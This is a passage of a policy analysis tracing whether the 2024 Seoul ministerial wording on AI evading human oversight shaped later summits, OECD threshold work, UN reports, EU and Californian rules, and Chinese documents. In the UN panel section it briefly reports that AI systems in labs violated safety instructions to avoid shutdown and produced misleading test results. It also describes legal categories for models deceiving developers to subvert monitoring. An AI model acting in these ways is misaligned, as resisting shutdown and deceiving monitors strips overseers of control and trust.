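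The UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024 fits this pattern. *US-China perspectives* collected official statements on extreme risks from AI, but from the resolution it quoted only a list of qualities that good AI systems have, such as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical". This suggests that the resolution contains little about loss of control, though the quotation was selected for another purpose and so isn't conclusive.

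The OECD revised its principles in early May 2024, less than three weeks before the summit. In the revised version, it reportedly asks for ways to override, repair or shut down AI systems that show undesired behaviour. This is a little closer to the Seoul statement than most demands for control, because the problem is the system's own behaviour. But undesired behaviour could be as mild as a chatbot giving bad advice, and a system that people can shut down is still under control.

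The last candidate is the EU's AI Act. On the usual account, the Council of the EU, where ministers of the 27 member states vote, gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers signed in Seoul. The law is dated 13 June, but the earlier date is fairer to use here because the Council was voting on a finished text. The Act also counts as multilateral for this comparison, since ministers from many governments approved its wording.

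The relevant passage is recital 110, which people usually cite for repeating both Bletchley's "issues of control" and the G7's concern about self-replicating models. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the legislators' reasons for it. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles, but recitals do not normally create duties themselves. The Seoul statement creates no duties either, so if it can recognise a risk, the reasons that governments give for a binding law can too.

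A better reason for caution is that the recital seems to report what international discussions had already identified, so it is closer to an endorsement than a new finding. The EU had taken part in both discussions. Repeating the two phrases in a law gave them more weight, and using them to explain "systemic risks" from general-purpose models arguably assigns them a level of severity that the G7 code did not. But neither phrase, alone or combined with the other, describes an AI system evading human oversight.

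## Did the Seoul wording commit governments to anything, and did they repeat it?

The ministers set themselves one task with a deadline. In paragraph W3, they planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. That summit met in Paris in February 2025, and its final text contained no thresholds. Governments did not repeat the warning about AI evading human oversight in Paris or at the New Delhi summit a year later. European and Californian rules for AI developers and Chinese official documents went on to address this risk more concretely, but little evidence connects them to the Seoul wording.

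### The thresholds that ministers planned

W3 commits governments to very little. Each government only "plans" to do the work, with the "ambition" of producing proposals that others may then consider, so it could hardly break its word. The ministers also named no ministry or organisation to do the work. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, was firmer in the UK Government press release that day: "we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

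Some work followed, mostly at the OECD, which ran a public consultation and an expert survey on thresholds between August and October 2024. In its call for responses, *Seeking your views*, the OECD cited Seoul as part of the background and wrote that 27 countries and 16 companies had "committed to setting risk thresholds", which is stronger than what the ministers had signed.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, reported the results. They invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part, and asked them to rate 98 statements. The survey separated several kinds of threshold:

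- a risk threshold is a level of probability and severity of harm;
- a capability threshold combines what a model can do with whether its safeguards are adequate;
- a red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

The ministers had asked for something like a risk threshold, but measured as if the model had no adequate safeguards.

Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. They disagreed on how to justify a particular threshold and how many there should be, and some doubted that thresholds were the right tool. The OECD heard preliminary results in November 2024, according to its meeting summary (OECD, 2025). Three of the paper's six authors worked at the OECD. In August 2025, six months after the ministers' deadline, they and their colleagues still found it "unclear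 what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

The Seoul wording came up in Paris, but only on the margins of the summit. Three days before the summit opened, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute held a session with speakers from AI companies, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear industry. The OECD's programme for the session, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, cited the ambition that 27 countries and the EU had agreed in the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

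A later account, the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, shows that the experts were still far from a proposal. American aviation rules set the acceptable chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight hour. Participants thought a similar number would be hard to find for AI, because the systems are new, keep changing and have so many uses. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The organisers wrote that the discussions had "started this urgent process", but they left open, among other questions, what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. The ministers had hoped to have proposals by then. Before the summit, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* had likewise called Paris the ideal place to "kick off" the work.

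### Paris and New Delhi

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the Paris statement, which the AI Action Summit (2025) adopted on 11 February. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". In the same paragraph they promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", but did not mention severe risks or AI evading oversight.

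Of the 27 countries that signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, 21 signed the Paris statement. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States did not. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The United States probably had the opposite objection, since Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit.

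Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, which quoted the British explanation, argued that Paris should have built on Seoul's promises about thresholds but "ignored them entirely". This is accurate about the text that governments signed, though a little unfair to the experts at the side session. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the organisers also left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. Scientists did deliver one product of the earlier summits on schedule, publishing the full international report on AI safety in January 2025, as the ministers had hoped.

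The New Delhi declaration, from the AI Impact Summit (2026), has more signatories but weaker wording. It is supported by 87 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Every country that signed in Seoul supports it except Nigeria and Türkiye. The signatories wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration does not refer to severe risks, loss of control or evading oversight.

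The New Delhi text also omits loss-of-control risk, even though the United States and Britain endorsed it, so their absence from the Paris statement probably doesn't explain the omission there. No government retracted what it had signed in Seoul, but governments stopped repeating it in their joint statements.

### The G7, the United States and China

In its 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7 had warned about models copying themselves, so it was a natural forum for returning to the subject. G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at their summit in Évian in June 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the AI discussions centred on child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure, and that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. Later that month, the United States and 34 other countries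 signed a joint statement on AI that Tanner and colleagues describe as pro-growth.

A September 2026 agreement between the United States and China is less relevant than its wording suggests. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and that the Chinese version of the text just uses "AI". The two governments agreed to exchange views on "risks and benefits" but did not name any.

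Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported on 26 September that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, described the Chinese statement as a single page with few details. A channel for incidents would be as useful after an ordinary cyberattack as it would be if a model escaped its developers.

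### Scientists and states at the United Nations

In September 2024, four months after Seoul, the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which states undertook "to ensure human oversight of technology". Like many of the texts from before Seoul, the Compact calls for oversight. It does not describe AI escaping that oversight.

A scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 was much blunter than the ministers in Seoul, who had written only of a "potential" capability or propensity. In its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the 40-member panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking". It reported that researchers had already observed AI systems in laboratories violating safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and warned that leading systems were getting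 better at recognising tests and producing misleading results that would favour their continued operation.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, went further in the press release from the United Nations (2026), saying science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". The panel included Chinese, American and Russian members, but all 40 served in their personal capacities. According to its disclaimer, the report does not represent the position of any government or of the UN, so it is evidence of what states had been told by July 2026, not of what they accepted.

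Governments heard the findings a few days later in Geneva, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his four priorities, according to IISD, which reports on UN meetings. A co-chair of the session on safety recalled his call for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. This is close to what the ministers had planned in W3. But the session's opening speeches, in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, were mostly about making different countries' rules compatible.

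The dialogue's two co-chairs then published a summary which, like the chair's summary at Bletchley, had not been agreed by states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists its recurring themes as global divides in AI, capacity, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. The co-chairs also identified four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the first as the promise and wide-ranging implications of AI, and the second as persistent divides in infrastructure, computing power and skills.

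The consultations before Geneva may help explain why the Seoul clause faded. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many countries cannot yet build or test advanced models, and they have an understandable interest in getting access to them before discussing how people might lose control of them. As more of these countries joined the negotiations, a clause like Seoul's probably became harder to agree on.

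### Rules for developers in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Independent experts drafted a code of practice explaining how, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and mentions misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible causes. It also lists the ability to evade human oversight among the model capabilities that could be a source of systemic risk.

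A company that signs the code has to work out how people could lose control of its model, test for this, and decide whether the risk is acceptable by criteria it has set in advance. If it is not, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It also has to report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the duties in the Act apply to companies that do not sign.

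California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is closer to the Seoul clause in its wording. The law covers the risk that a frontier model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. One way the model could do so is by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The Seoul statement set no numerical thresholds for "severe".

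Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover models they use only internally, which the Seoul text left out, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. An incident can be reportable if a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers that break the rules face penalties of up to a million dollars per violation.

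Under the European and Californian rules, developers define their own levels of dangerous capability and explain them to the authorities. Neither Europe nor California set the thresholds that ministers had planned in W3. In Seoul, Donelan had said that companies would set the risk levels beyond which they would not release a model, and governments would decide where risks become severe. Regulation now includes only the companies' part of this arrangement.

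### China after Seoul

China did not sign in Seoul, but its official language about loss of control became stronger afterwards. In September 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released an AI safety governance framework that described a future risk of AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself and, in the English version, "attempting to seize control from humans". The second edition, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control part of its governing principles. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* groups both editions with other Chinese initiatives as a response to "the risks of technological loss of control". The frameworks are guidance and do not legally bind developers.

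In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

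The Seoul ministers did not use the word "already" or mention human survival. But an essay in a party journal is not a government commitment, and it is very different from a text that China has negotiated with other countries. Still, the essay makes it harder to argue that China stayed out of the Seoul statement because its officials dismiss the danger.

### Did the Seoul wording make a difference?

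The record of the summits mostly supports the view that a hedged, non-binding sentence changes little. Governments could sign the oversight clause without giving anything up, and most later signed texts without the clause and did not explain why.

The opposing view is that shared wording gives later rules something to build on, and this does happen. In the Geneva session on safety, an adviser to the Japanese government said that Japan had based its national AI law on the OECD's AI principles, which are not binding either. Asked which existing texts could serve as common foundations, he named those principles and the Hiroshima process. Japan had also signed the Seoul statement, but he did not mention it in the three minutes he spoke.

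There is good evidence that W3 had some effect, because the OECD and the British institute cited it when they worked on thresholds. The evidence that the clause on evading oversight had an effect is much thinner. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* says that commitments from earlier summits gave the EU code of practice a platform to build on. Two of the memo's many authors, Bengio and Markus Anderljung, helped lead the drafting of the code, so the claim deserves some weight. But the memo does not link the code to the ministers' clause, and the commitments it refers to may well be the companies' pledges to publish safety frameworks.

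Similar wording doesn't prove that later texts drew on the Seoul clause, because their drafters had other possible sources. The Europeans had recital 110 of the EU AI Act, and the Californians had President Biden's 2023 executive order. Experts also carry ideas from one text to another. Bengio, for example, chaired the international report on AI safety and co-chaired the UN panel. A drafting record or a drafter's account that cites the Seoul clause as a source would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one.
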